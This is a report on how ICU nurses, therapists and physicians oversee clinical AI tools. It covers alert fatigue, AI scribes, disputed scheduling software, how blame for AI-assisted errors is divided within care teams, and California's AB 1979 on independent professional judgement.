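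Alert fatigue had the strongest association with intention to override. On a scale from 8 to 40, the average intention score was 9.4 among the least fatigued nurses and 18.9 among the most fatigued. Even the most fatigued nurses were, on average, not inclined to override, since the scale's midpoint is 24. Moral distress accounted statistically for about a third of the association between fatigue and intention. This part of the association was more than three times as strong among nurses who reported low psychological safety as among those who reported high safety.

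The nurses answered all the questions at one time, so the study cannot show that fatigue or a poor team climate makes them want to override alerts. Nurses who already think the alerts are useless may instead find them more tiring. The researchers had no record of what nurses actually did with alerts, and only one nurse in five had received formal training on any of the tools, so some answers may reflect attitudes towards AI in general. A stronger intention to override is also not necessarily worse, since one question described a stable patient whom the software had flagged as high-risk, and dismissing that alert could well be right.

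For oversight, it matters whether a nurse who overrides an alert tells anyone. If she dismisses it silently, she may protect her own patient, but the nurse on the next shift will not learn that the tool was wrong. Clej and colleagues suggest that overriding may become automatic or hidden in teams with low psychological safety. Nurses who feel safe might instead raise their doubts with a colleague, which would explain why they intended to override less. The study cannot confirm this, because its scale combined dismissing, overriding and modifying recommendations and did not measure whether nurses discussed them.

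Alerts can wear staff out even when they are not unusually inaccurate. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse and rapid response team member at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, told Scientific American that roughly half of the alerts from a central monitoring team were false. That would be a lower share than in Stanford's test, where it was about four in five. But hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every alert, which Mitchell said takes nurses away from patients already known to be at high risk. Kaiser Permanente replied that it rigorously tests and continuously monitors its systems, and that decisions remain with care teams.

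### What ICU nurses expect of themselves

ICU nurses in Istanbul said they would not follow AI without checking it. *Working With AI and Robotic Systems While Preserving Clinical Judgement* (Sengul, Yilmaz Akyaz and colleagues, 2026) reports on seven online focus groups held between April and June 2026 with 38 nurses from two hospitals. The nurses discussed five hypothetical situations, including a disagreement within the team and an AI recommendation that was persuasive but misleading.

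Most of the bedside staff regarded an AI recommendation as a reason to look at the patient again. One said she would first check the monitor data behind a recommendation, because they might be wrong. Another said that intensive care nurses already question doctors' orders and would question software at least as much. The staff welcomed help with documentation, transport and dose calculations, as long as they could refuse or stop it.

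These predictions come from people with little experience of the tools, since 35 of the 38 had never or only rarely used AI for problems in intensive care. Staff may also find it awkward to tell a group of colleagues that they would simply do what the computer suggests. The participants in the Ohio State experiment had not knowingly left the decision to the AI either, yet misleading predictions swayed them. A nurse can therefore sincerely say that she checks everything and still be misled. *Nurses Are Being Asked to Use AI Tools They Don't Trust* reports that the Institute for Healthcare Improvement has called relying on clinicians alone to double-check AI results "an unreliable safety strategy". It also reports a survey in which emergency and ICU nurses were among the least likely to feel adequately prepared for the tools on their units.

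The Istanbul nurses also expected to take the blame. One said that if nurses followed a recommendation without questioning it and it harmed the patient, the fault would be theirs. That belief could make nurses check more carefully, or it could make them follow software they doubt if they expect a bad outcome to be harder to defend after an override. The focus groups cannot show which effect is stronger. The nurses also thought that anyone answerable for a decision must be free to delay or reject the software's advice.

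In *Nurses’ Experiences With Artificial Intelligence*, Alanazi, Tawfik and colleagues (2026) surveyed 210 ICU nurses in six Egyptian hospitals and interviewed 14. All of them said they had used an AI-related tool, and 81% of those surveyed had received some training or support. The interviewed nurses thought such tools could help with alerts and communication, but worried about relying on them too much. The researchers had no usage logs or product names, so they could not verify which software the nurses meant or how they used it. After adjusting for experience, education and other factors, they found no statistically significant association between AI training and how often nurses missed or delayed care.

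### Speaking in front of a recorder

Software that records what people say can also affect whether they speak up. An ambient AI scribe listens to a conversation and drafts a note summarizing it. Between April and July 2025, researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) showed one to 52 ICU staff and asked how they would feel about using it on rounds, at handovers and in discussions about the goals of a patient's care (Jalilian, Manafi and colleagues, 2026, *Clinician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes in the Intensive Care Unit*). The group consisted of 28 physicians, nine nurses, five advanced practice practitioners and 10 respiratory therapists. Respiratory therapists are missing from nearly all the other research on clinical AI.

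Many participants were enthusiastic. Physicians described finishing notes at home, and a nurse said the reasons for a decision often get lost between the discussion and the note. If a therapist mentions on rounds that a patient's cough is weak, a scribe could put the remark in the record, where the physician on the next shift might read it.

But the therapist might also be less willing to say it. One respiratory therapist said the scribe could affect "the frankness of how someone describes a case", and another did not know whether the system would keep the audio, a transcript or only a summary. A physician in training compared the scribe to constant surveillance. Others expected people to choose their words more carefully and thought this would improve communication. Both could happen, because it is harder to voice a vague worry or criticize a senior colleague's plan in front of a recorder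 than to state a known fact clearly.

It is also unclear who would notice a mistake in the scribe's draft. Participants generally assumed that clinicians would review and edit the text before signing it. Advanced practice practitioners worried about errors with soft-spoken or accented speakers, and one senior physician had the same fear about his or her own accent. If only the physician reviews the draft of a ward round, a nurse or therapist whose words the scribe got wrong may not see the error until it is in the record.

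The scribe was not yet in use on these wards, so the interviews show what staff expected rather than how they behaved. The researchers recruited volunteers by email and at educational events, and the demonstration may have influenced their answers. They caution that they may have missed some concerns because they interviewed too few people in some professions. The therapists generally supported better documentation and did not expect the scribe to disrupt their work, but 10 therapists from one health system cannot represent the profession.

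### Which tasks staff would hand over

Staff do not want to check everything that software does. Bienefeld, Keller and Grote (2024), in *Human-AI Teaming in Critical Care*, compared the views of 19 data scientists with those of 61 ICU clinicians (25 physicians and 36 nurses) on six tasks. The data scientists answered repeated anonymous surveys and saw the group's results after each round, a procedure known as a Delphi survey. For each task, they chose one of four levels:

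1. AI cannot significantly help people.
2. AI helps, but people are always needed.
3. AI could do the task alone, but people make it more reliable.
4. AI does the task without human input, and people step in only when something goes wrong.

| Task | Level data scientists chose | Data scientists who thought AI should be used | What clinicians said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring patient data | 4 | 92% | Yes, if it is so reliable that they need not watch it |
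| Documenting care | 3 | 100% | Yes, with staff mainly checking for errors |
| Analysing medical data | 3 | 92% | Yes, if they decide whether to follow the advice |
| Prescribing | 2 | 92% | Yes, but AI must not start a treatment itself |
| Diagnosis | 2 | 53% | Yes, if they make the final decision |
| Interacting with patients | 1 | 0% | No |

The clinicians gave their views in interviews and did not vote on the levels, so the table compares answers to somewhat different questions. The exact percentages for the levels also deserve little weight, because Bienefeld and colleagues describe two experts as 18.2% of the group, which would fit 11 respondents rather than 19.

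The two groups differed most over diagnosis. Nearly half of the data scientists thought AI should not be used for it, citing bias, lack of transparency and the threat to physicians' professional identity. None of the clinicians said they were worried about their own status. They were more concerned that software would treat every patient the same way, and one nurse gave the example of a blood pressure that one patient tolerates and another does not. Hart objected to giving a dialysis patient routine fluids for a similar reason.

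Both groups were most willing to hand over monitoring, although it is also where bedside staff might catch a model's misses. A nurse said current systems create "double effort" because staff still have to do the monitoring themselves and also supervise the AI. One data scientist was relaxed about occasional failures, saying "it's not that patients will die from this", but in intensive care they could. The clinicians' support depended on very high reliability, and the deterioration models in the Stanford and Epic studies fell far short of it.

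Bienefeld and colleagues conclude that clinicians who are fully accountable for AI-assisted decisions need to be able to interpret the system's output, predict its behavior and control it. By his own account, Hart understood what the alert meant but still could not change what followed from it.

### Evidence from unions and companies

Much of what nurses have said publicly about hospital AI comes through organisations with a stake in the debate. The largest recent collection of this testimony is *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report from the AI Now Institute, which calls its health research "action-oriented" in *Expanding Our AI and Healthcare Portfolio*. According to the Mexican newspaper El Financiero, Wells and Park held eight focus groups between April and June 2026 with 16 registered nurses from six US states, and a workshop in September with about 60 nurses. All the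 participants belonged to National Nurses United, a union that has criticised how hospitals use AI.

Wells and Park argue that hospitals often expect nurses to work with untested tools without telling them who is responsible for errors. One of their main examples is Timpani, scheduling software used in more than 130 HCA Healthcare hospitals. Timpani helps determine how many people are on a ward to check clinical AI tools, though it is not clinical AI in the usual sense because it does not advise on patients' care. Nurses said it had ignored requests for days off and, in one case, left an intensive care shift severely understaffed. A psychiatric nurse in Missouri said nobody at his hospital could change the schedules, and that staff could reach the Nashville team that controlled them only through the app.

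HCA replied that nursing leaders at its hospitals can change or override schedules when patients' needs require it, and that nurses get 98% of their shift preferences. It also said that comments from 16 people affiliated with a union were not a reasonable way to measure the software's effect. Wells and Park acknowledge that they cannot say how common the nurses' experiences are. The two accounts of who can change a schedule could both be true, since a manager may have a power that a nurse on the ward does not know about or cannot get anyone to use. Figures on how often managers at each hospital changed schedules would help settle this.

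The union later reported, from its own survey of 256 nurses who use Timpani, that the software made understaffed shifts more likely, according to WUSF's *HCA nurses protest at Tampa tech firm* (2026). Palantir, the technology company that helped develop Timpani, had earlier called the union's claims baseless and said its software helps hospitals and prevents deaths. WGCU's *Nurses from HCA facilities to protest use of Palantir app* (2026) reports that the union represents nurses at 20 HCA facilities and was starting contract negotiations at 18 of them. The union therefore has a reason to publicise complaints, and HCA and Palantir have a reason to dismiss them.

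In an earlier survey by the same union, 40% of nurses whose hospitals used automated systems to predict patients' outcomes, complications and discharge needs said they could not change the scores to reflect their own judgement (reported by Advisory Board, 2024). This restriction may be reasonable, because a score that nurses could edit freely would no longer provide a second opinion. But nurses do need a way to record their disagreement and get a response, and the 40% figure does not show whether they had one.

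Surveys in the trade press and by consultancies need similar caution. Diaz (2026), in *AI is making hospital nursing professionals feel watched*, reports that 65% of respondents said AI was tracking their behaviour. The weight this figure deserves depends on who answered and how the pollster recruited them. The UCLA interviews make the worry about surveillance more credible but cannot show how common it is. McKinsey's *Ushering in the next era of frontline nursing with AI* is more favourable and reports that more than 500 US nurses expressed strong belief in AI's potential. McKinsey is a consultancy, and its article recommends that organisations redesign nursing work.

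In 2023, UC Davis Health in California tried BioButton, a sensor worn on the chest, in its bone marrow transplant unit. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative there, told Scientific American that the alerts were vague and that nurses noticed deterioration in the sickest patients much faster. Before the device arrived, nurses asked how it would work on different body types and how quickly they would have to respond to alerts. Beebe said that hospital leaders had few clear answers, and that she and her colleagues came across as resistant to technology. Nurses heard that the device could help detect bleeding strokes early, but Beebe disputed this because it measured neither slurred speech nor difficulty waking, which can appear before vital signs change. As a union representative, Beebe is an interested source, but the hospital confirmed part of her account when it stopped using the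 device after about a year, saying that its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring.

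## How responsibility can be divided within a team

The ICU nurses in Istanbul expected to take the blame if they followed bad AI advice and it harmed a patient. A court's ruling on compensation would not settle whether they deserved that blame, which is a moral question.

The hypothetical ventilator patient shows why the moral question is hard. Suppose the physician follows the tool's prediction and orders the breathing tube removed, but the patient cannot clear the airway and staff have to reinsert the tube in an emergency. The therapist knew the patient had a weak cough, the nurse knew about the recent sedative, and the pharmacist knew how slowly failing kidneys clear the drug.

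### Many hands

The political philosopher Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to a harm that it is hard to say who is responsible, and no single contribution seems enough to justify blame. The therapist can say that some patients with a weak cough do well, and the developer can say that the tool only gives advice. The nurse gave the sedative as ordered, nobody told the pharmacist that the tube was coming out, and nobody objected to the physician's order.

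Suppose also that the physician would have waited only after hearing at least two of the three warnings. The therapist, the nurse and the pharmacist could then each truthfully say that speaking up alone would have changed nothing. If all three excuses succeed, nobody is responsible for the silence.

Thompson offered two tests for finding the individuals responsible within a group, and *What is the role of individual accountability in patient safety?* (Aveling, Parker and Dixon-Woods, 2015) applied them to hospitals. The person's act or omission must have contributed to the outcome, and the person must not have acted in ignorance or under compulsion. The contribution need not be decisive, so "my warning alone would not have been enough" is a weak excuse. Aveling and colleagues treat the tests as a minimum, so someone who meets both may still not deserve blame.

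In one study, based on more than 660 hours of observation and interviews with 126 people at three English and two African hospitals, the person closest to a bad outcome was rarely the only one responsible, but their contribution was rarely negligible. The study covered ordinary hospital work rather than AI. Adding software brings in more contributors, such as the developer and the managers who chose the tool, and most of them work away from the patient.

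### Blaming the nearest person

When many people contribute to a failure, people often blame whoever was closest to it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

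One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots in control, and they responded wrongly to a stall they could have corrected. American news reports focused on the pilots' loss of control. Airbus already knew these sensors could ice up on this model and had begun to replace them, but nobody had yet replaced the ones on that aircraft.

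Elish does not deny that the pilots made serious mistakes, but she argues that designers, managers and regulators also controlled what happened, and that blame did not spread as widely as control. She chose well-known accidents to explain the idea, so they cannot show how often it happens. Her counterexample is Therac-25, a radiation machine of the 1980s that gave patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that it had delivered no dose. Press reports blamed the computer rather than the technicians. By the time the accidents became public, investigators had spent months on them and traced the fault to the manufacturer. A hospital that investigates before it names anyone may therefore be less likely to blame the wrong person.

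Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, apply a similar idea to legal liability. A liability sink is a clinician who absorbs liability for software they could neither control nor fully understand, much as a heat sink draws unwanted heat away from a machine. In the usual design, the software makes a recommendation and the clinician accepts or replaces it, acting as a "sense-check" on the machine. Lawton, who heads clinical AI at a hospital trust in Bradford, listed being "a potential liability sink" among his competing interests.

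Medical Protection, an organisation that defends doctors, warns that clinicians could be blamed whether they follow or reject an AI's advice, according to Mondaq's *doctors bots and the buck*. If they reject sound advice, a patient's lawyers may call that negligent, and if they follow bad advice, they are the obvious target for a claim. Medical Protection has an interest in limiting claims against its members, but clinicians who cannot tell good advice from bad do face this dilemma.

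Blame can also harm the person who receives it, even when an employer pays the compensation. Lawton and colleagues note that clinicians involved in a patient's injury can develop depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress. Many cope partly by learning from the mistake, which is difficult if nobody can explain why the software made it.

Most of these warnings are about physicians, but at night the person nearest a closed-loop ventilator is usually a nurse or a respiratory therapist. Giving bedside staff a part in oversight may help them catch errors. But if the hospital doesn't give them the means to carry out their new duties, it also has more people to blame.

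### Knowledge and control

Many philosophers judge whether blame is fair using two conditions that go back to Aristotle. The person must have had enough control over the act, and must have understood well enough what they were doing and what was likely to follow. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, explain that lack of control excuses someone only if it did not come from recklessness, and ignorance only if it did not come from negligence. For example, a physician who never asked about a patient's cough is not excused merely because they didn't know about it.

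Habli and colleagues tested the conditions on the AI Clinician, a research system from Imperial College London that recommends doses of fluid and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. It uses 48 items from the patient's record and gives new advice for every four-hour period. A physician can accept or reject the advice but cannot change how the system produces it, and often cannot find out how it did so. The system also lacks some information that staff can see. The record does not capture fluid lost through the skin and breath, so the system might recommend more fluid for a patient who is visibly waterlogged.

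They conclude that physicians meet both conditions for the final choice, but that nobody robustly meets them for the system's own decisions. Physicians could work out the right dose themselves each time, but then the system would add little. If they accept its advice blindly, they have even less knowledge and control.

Someone can meet the conditions for being responsible for one act but not for another, so it helps to specify what each person is responsible for. The table does this for the ventilator patient.

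| | What they know | What they control |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | The overall plan, the tool's rating, whatever colleagues report | The order to remove the tube |
| Respiratory therapist | The weak cough, how the patient breathes | Reporting the cough, asking for a delay |
| Nurse | The recent sedative, how alert the patient is | Reporting both, adjusting sedation within limits |
| Pharmacist | How slowly the drug clears in kidney failure | Warning colleagues, recommending another drug or dose |
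| Hospital | The tool's past results, if anyone collects them | Whether staff use the tool, staffing, how disputes are settled |
| Developer | The tool's design and known faults | The design, and what users learn about it |

The physician meets both conditions for being responsible for the order, since asking a few questions would have revealed the missing facts. The therapist meets them for reporting the cough but not for the order. The nurse knows that she gave the sedative, but she may not know that kidney failure prolongs its effect, so her silence is easier to excuse. The pharmacist knows about the effect but, if working from a central pharmacy, may not know that anyone plans to remove the tube. None of the four meets the conditions for the tool's rating.

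Better software could give staff more knowledge. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a diagnostic system that records the probability it assigns to every option at each step. A reviewer can remove a test result and run the case again to see whether the diagnosis changes. Among 546 past emergency admissions, the system was confident but wrong in four, and the researchers traced each of these errors to a single imaging report. Such a record would help an investigator after a patient's injury more than a physician during a ward round, and it would omit any sign that nobody had entered, such as a weak cough.

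Lawton and colleagues propose that the software instead display the predicted result of each option, such as removing the tube today or tomorrow, and leave the recommendation to people. They think clinicians could more comfortably answer for a decision made this way. But Smith, Birchley and Ives (2023) argue in *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision-making* that if physicians cannot check how the software calculated a probability, they face much the same problem as with a recommendation. The Ohio State experiment supports this doubt, since misleading percentages swayed its participants.

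### One physician answers for everything

The simplest arrangement makes one physician responsible for the whole decision, including any use of AI. Its main advantage is that someone has to put the facts together. The cough, the sedative and the kidney failure matter most in combination, and a physician who knows that nobody else is responsible for the result has a strong reason to ask about all three.

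Patients also want to know whom to ask. In focus groups for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, one patient said about responsibility, "There has to be a physician behind it." England's National Health Service already gives each admitted patient a named consultant, a senior physician. In *'Team-in-the-loop'*, Morgan, Hashem and colleagues (2023) describe this as concentrating a team's responsibility in one senior person.

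*Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* adds the philosophical argument that a clinician cannot transfer accountability to software, because software has no capacity for moral choice. This is a good reason not to blame the software, but it does not show that the physician must take all the blame, because the therapist, the hospital's managers and the developer's staff are moral agents too.

Smith and colleagues raise the main objection. A physician can fairly be held responsible for a colleague's bad advice because the physician can question the colleague and follow the reasoning. Hospitals buy AI because it can process information in ways that people cannot, so they cannot reasonably expect a physician to spot all of its errors. Some physicians did not catch even the extreme doses in the London simulation. Physicians may also have little freedom to ignore a tool that their hospital has paid for,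 their insurer expects them to use, and the patient has asked for.

Separating the duty to explain from blame keeps much of the appeal of having one responsible physician. A family can reasonably expect one physician to tell them what happened and why, even when someone else is mostly at fault.

### Each profession answers for its own field

Responsibility could instead follow expertise. The therapist would answer for assessing the airway, the pharmacist for advice about drugs, and the nurse for what she observes and gives. This fits the knowledge condition much better, because nobody has to answer for facts that only a colleague had. It also gives the therapist a reason to mention the cough, since the physician's signature would no longer excuse the therapist for leaving it out.

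Hospitals already divide responsibility within teams to some extent. Morgan and colleagues cite an analysis of a lung cancer team which found that each practitioner may remain liable for their own discipline when the team makes a joint decision. They write that in England and Wales, the senior physician may be accountable for the decision while colleagues keep partial responsibility according to their roles. Morgan and colleagues worked mainly from existing literature and did not test whether this arrangement catches more errors.

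Dividing responsibility by profession is difficult when an AI model's output falls within more than one field. If a model rates whether a patient is ready to come off a ventilator, the physician may assume that the respiratory therapist checks the rating because it concerns the ventilator, while the therapist may assume that the physician checks it because it informs a medical order. The rating could then go unchecked even if both do their own jobs well.

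Staff may also know something and be unable to act on it. Morgan and colleagues describe how hierarchy can keep junior staff from sharing opinions and even facts, partly because seniors' assessments affect their careers. Aveling and colleagues found staff in all five hospitals who feared the consequences of speaking up. Fear of a reprimand is weaker than compulsion, so it does not fully excuse a therapist who lets a patient come to harm. But a physician who punishes people for speaking up bears some responsibility for what they keep to themselves.

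### The team answers jointly

Nobody in the ventilator case had all the facts, and the team failed largely because of poor communication. That is the best reason for holding the team responsible as a group. If the nurse shares responsibility for the outcome, she cannot treat a weak cough as only the therapist's concern. A nurse quoted in *Perceptions and Enhancement Needs of Psychiatric Nurses on Patient Safety Competency* said that no one could take a "not my problem" attitude, because one shift's observations guide the next.

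Morgan and colleagues prefer "team in the loop" to the usual "human in the loop" because hospital staff oversee decisions by questioning one another, asking for reasons and seeking a senior's advice. A team that defers to an AI recommendation may end that discussion too early.

When several people share a responsibility, it can easily turn out that no one takes it. *Research funders' roles and perceived responsibilities*, a study of how Swedish funders see their role in putting research into practice, notes this risk in its discussion of "many hands". Staff may also disagree about which responsibilities they share. Nurses interviewed for *Awakening consciousness* reported that some doctors regarded safe care as the nurses' job.

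Joint blame is also unfair to anyone who tried to prevent the harm. An ICU team changes with every shift, so the people on duty when the patient deteriorates may not be the ones who made the decision. A joint duty to explain what went wrong and correct it is easier to defend, because even a member who did nothing wrong can reasonably share it.

### The hospital and the developer carry most of it

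A hospital decides whether to use a tool, who sees its output and how many people are on duty to check it. The developer decides what data the tool uses and what to tell its customers. One change by either can protect thousands of patients, which is a strong reason to give hospitals and developers most of the responsibility.

Smith and colleagues argue that developers can be held responsible because they meet two tests, which are close to the conditions of control and knowledge. The company must have acted voluntarily, and a reasonable person must have been able to foresee the consequences. Nobody forces a company to sell clinical software, and it can foresee that wrong output will sometimes harm a patient. Smith and colleagues also worry that a company has less reason to fix its product if it knows clinicians will take the blame, and companies in other industries have been willing to sell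 products with known problems. They want developers to share responsibility with clinicians rather than carry all of it.

Responsibility may not require direct control. *Diffused responsibility* (Bleher and Braun, 2022) discusses the philosopher Daniel Tigard's comparison with pets. We hold owners responsible for damage their pets do, even though owners do not control every movement. A hospital that chooses to use an unpredictable tool could similarly be responsible for harm the tool causes.

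But focusing on organisations can excuse individuals who deserve blame. Aveling and colleagues observed a meeting at one of the African hospitals about twin babies who had died after staff failed to act on signs of worsening sepsis. The doctor on duty had not come in. The senior doctor running the meeting accepted that the system might have problems but told staff, "you must do your part". *Current challenges and future perspectives for patient safety in surgery* makes the same point about hand hygiene, where compliance can be as low as 5% to 30%. A hospital can put a dispenser at every door, but staff still have to use it. However, staff have almost complete control over whether they wash their hands and less over whether they recognise a hidden error in a model, so the comparison supports blaming them for neglecting simple duties but not for missing every AI error.

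A hospital is also a group of people, so blaming it raises the problem of many hands again. Bleher and Braun explain that in Germany the head physician is legally responsible for a department and management for staff and equipment, but a patient's own physician can still face a claim. Dividing responsibility between clinicians and developers is no easier. *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*, a study of an AI tool's prospective users, notes that many people propose sharing responsibility but few have worked out how.

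### Three versions of the ventilator case

In the first version of the case, nobody mentions the cough, the sedative or the kidneys before the physician gives the order. In the second, the physician overrules the therapist's objection. In the third, nobody speaks up, and the developer has known for months that the tool overrates patients with kidney failure but has told no one. The table shows who would be responsible for the harm in each version.

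| Position | Nobody spoke | Therapist overruled | Developer hid a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| One physician | Physician | Physician | Physician |
| Each profession | Each person who kept a relevant fact back, and the physician for not asking | Physician, plus the nurse and pharmacist for any silence of their own | As when nobody spoke, unless the developer also counts as having a field |
| The whole team | Everyone | Everyone, including the therapist | Everyone |
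| Hospital and developer | Mainly the hospital, if it had no routine for gathering what staff knew | Mainly the hospital, if it had no way to settle the dispute | Mainly the developer, and the hospital if it should have found out |

The four positions differ most over the therapist. Where nobody spoke, the therapist is blameless if one physician answers for everything, but seriously at fault if each profession answers for its own field. Where the therapist objected, only joint responsibility still assigns the therapist a share, even though the therapist did what the profession required. That result is hard to accept, and it would teach staff that speaking up does not protect them.

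The overruled objection also shows the limits of blaming the hospital. If the physician refused to assess the patient's cough, most of the fault is the physician's, however poor the hospital's procedures were. But the physician may have assessed it and judged that another day on the ventilator was riskier. A bad outcome does not prove that judgment wrong, so a fair review would examine how the physician dealt with the objection.

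If the physician then tells the therapist to remove the tube and the therapist does it, the therapist contributes to the harm despite having warned against it. An order from someone with more authority reduces the therapist's blame, but how much depends on how obvious the danger was. Adam Hart, the nurse in Nevada, refused to give fluids that he thought could flood a patient's lungs. A therapist who only thought the removal was premature would have much less reason to refuse.

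The example of the hidden fault is the clearest argument against holding one physician responsible for everything. The physician could not have known about the fault, so blaming them would make them a moral crumple zone. The developer knew about it and could have warned people. If the developer had told a hospital manager who failed to pass the warning on, much of the blame would shift to the hospital.

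The bedside staff would still bear some responsibility, because the weak cough was a reason to wait whether or not the tool was faulty. The fault might partly excuse their silence, since the therapist could have assumed that the tool had taken the cough into account. If nothing at the bedside had contradicted the tool's rating, the staff would be in the same position as the Therac-25 technicians and deserve no blame.

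A combination of the positions works better than any one alone, because no single position gives a fair answer in all three versions. The physician is responsible for the order and for explaining it to the family, each profession for passing on what it knows, the hospital for how staff settle disputes and learn of warnings, and the developer for disclosing faults.

### Does adding overseers dilute responsibility?

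One objection to any arrangement with so many people is that each will do less. Bleher and Braun connect this concern with the bystander effect, in which people in a group fail to help because nobody feels responsible enough to act. The less experienced nurses in the double-checking trial showed a similar tendency.

Part of the objection rests on the mistake of treating blame like compensation. Compensation is a fixed sum, so if two people share it, each pays less. But if two people watch a patient choke and either could easily have helped, each may be fully to blame. People may still behave as if responsibility shrinks when others share it.

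How much diluted responsibility matters depends on who could notice the error. Suppose one overseer properly examines 90% of a tool's outputs. If three overseers work independently and each examines only 54%, together they still examine about 90% (1 − 0.46³), so dilution would have to be severe before three did worse than one. But if only the therapist can notice the weak cough, a fall in the therapist's attention from 90% to 54% raises the chance of missing it from 10% to 46%.

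The usual answer to diluted responsibility is to give each person a named task. For example, the therapist must report the strength of the patient's cough before anyone removes a breathing tube, and the physician must respond to the report. Bleher and Braun similarly argue that gaps in responsibility are avoidable and arise when its spread is managed badly. Named tasks help most where dilution does the most harm, which is when only one person has the knowledge to do a check, because that person then knows that nobody else will do it.

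Everyone has to know who is responsible. In *Patient handover between ambulance crew and healthcare professionals in Icelandic emergency departments*, most participants said that one professional always had the greatest responsibility, but it could be unclear who that was. Written rules may not solve this. At the English hospitals that Aveling and colleagues studied, staff said there were so many policies, and they changed so often, that nobody could keep up.

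Naming people can also recreate the moral crumple zone. *How not to waste a crisis* describes a hospital, under the pseudonym Appleby, whose leaders attributed a series of serious incidents mainly to the behaviour of clinical staff. They tightened the rules, named the people responsible and told them there would be checks. These measures make sense if carelessness caused the incidents, but if a staff shortage caused them, the measures would only establish in advance whom to blame.

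A person assigned a task therefore needs enough time and authority to do it, and someone has to act when a colleague ignores the result. Otherwise the work may stop, as Aveling and colleagues found at one African hospital. Nurses there could not challenge physicians who skipped the surgical safety checklist, and nobody was responsible for monitoring its use. The hospital eventually abandoned the checklist.

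## What laws and professional rules require

A hospital can name people to check its AI, but laws and professional rules limit how it divides the work and determine what it owes a patient when the checks fail. Statutes and court decisions bind everyone they cover, and breaking them can lead to a fine, an order to stop or a duty to pay compensation. A regulator's code of conduct binds the members of one profession, who can lose their licence for ignoring it. A professional association's statement or a government commission's report is only a recommendation, although a lawyer may use it in court as evidence of good practice.

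### California's law on independent judgement

Starting 1 January 2027, Assembly Bill 1979 (AB 1979) requires hospitals, clinics and physicians' offices to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed professional "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" whenever AI output informs a patient's care. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 30 September 2026, and GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) reproduces the enacted text.

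The duty applies to AI whose predictions, recommendations or analyses aid decisions about diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care, so it covers deterioration alerts, dose suggestions and weaning predictions. The law protects nurses, pharmacists and respiratory therapists as well as physicians, but only within each profession's scope of practice. If a respiratory therapist concludes that a patient's cough is too weak for the breathing tube to come out, the law does not let the therapist cancel the physician's order, and it does not require the physician to ask about the cough.

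AB 1979 also bars hospitals from letting AI independently perform clinical functions that the law reserves for licensed professionals. They also may not use AI to direct or guide unlicensed staff in performing these functions, for example by coaching an aide through a change of ventilator settings. AB 1979 exempts documentation and communication that involve no professional judgement, such as automatic reminders.

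The statute does not define "independently", which matters for closed-loop ventilation. A hospital could argue that a ventilator does not act independently if it stays within limits set by staff, but a critic could reply that nobody approves the individual changes. An older mode that follows fixed rules might not count as AI at all. It is also unclear whether the ban will stop anything hospitals do now. Spokespeople for the bill's author, Assemblymember Mia Bonta, and for the nurses' union behind it gave no examples, according to World Journal's *加州新法 禁AI獨立執行醫療任務 須確保由專業人員判斷決策*, a Chinese-language report based on the Mercury News.

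### What the earlier drafts demanded

Legislators weakened AB 1979 several times. The Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 1979* (2026) describes the March draft, and the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) covers the April draft. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) describes the July draft and lists the changes since the spring.

| Version | Main rule for hospitals |
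|---|---|
| 19 March | No AI for any activity that requires a licensed professional's judgement |
| 23 April | Ensure that no clinical decision rests solely on AI output, and that a professional exercises independent judgement when approving a decision based on it |
| 2 July | Take reasonable steps so that professionals retain the ability to exercise independent judgement, with specified penalties for hospitals, clinics and physicians |
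| 30 September (enacted) | The same duty, with no penalty specified for hospitals |

The April draft would have required hospitals to ensure that professionals used their judgement. Farouk (2026), in *Vote NO on AB 1979*, objected on behalf of the California Hospital Association that this created an "accountability mismatch", because the hospital would answer for something only the practitioner could do. The objection has some merit, since a hospital cannot observe whether a physician thought about a recommendation or simply clicked "accept". But a hospital controls whether staff have time to think, whether they know the tool's error rate, and whether its policies punish them for disagreeing. The enacted duty concerns those conditions, although the law does not list which steps are reasonable.

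The change also weakened the protection against automation bias. In support of the bill, Bonta cited a 2023 experiment in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73% to 62% when they had help from a systematically biased model. Those clinicians could still use their own judgment, so a hospital could comply with AB 1979 and still see the same fall in accuracy.

Enforcement also changed as the bill was redrafted. CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026) collects official summaries of the successive drafts. Several include a warning that the new duties would expand the scope of a crime, because breaking the state's rules for licensed hospitals and clinics is generally a crime. Legislators then moved the duties to a different legal code, and in the final summary that warning applies only to the bill's privacy rules for health chatbots. The enacted law gives the state's medical boards jurisdiction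 over violations by physicians. Licensing boards may also seek a court order if a violation amounts to practising without a licence. Other remedies under existing law remain available, but the section specifies no fine for a hospital that fails to protect its nurses' judgement.

*Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes AB 1979 under the heading "The Clinician Makes the Final Call". The heading simplifies the statute, which does not specify whose judgement prevails when a nurse and a physician disagree about an AI output.

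### Who supported the law

The California Nurses Association sponsored AB 1979. Its president, Sandy Reding, called nurses "the last line of defense" in National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills* and said that they catch errors every day. The Boston drug-error study supports her claim for faulty medication orders, but no comparable count exists for AI errors.

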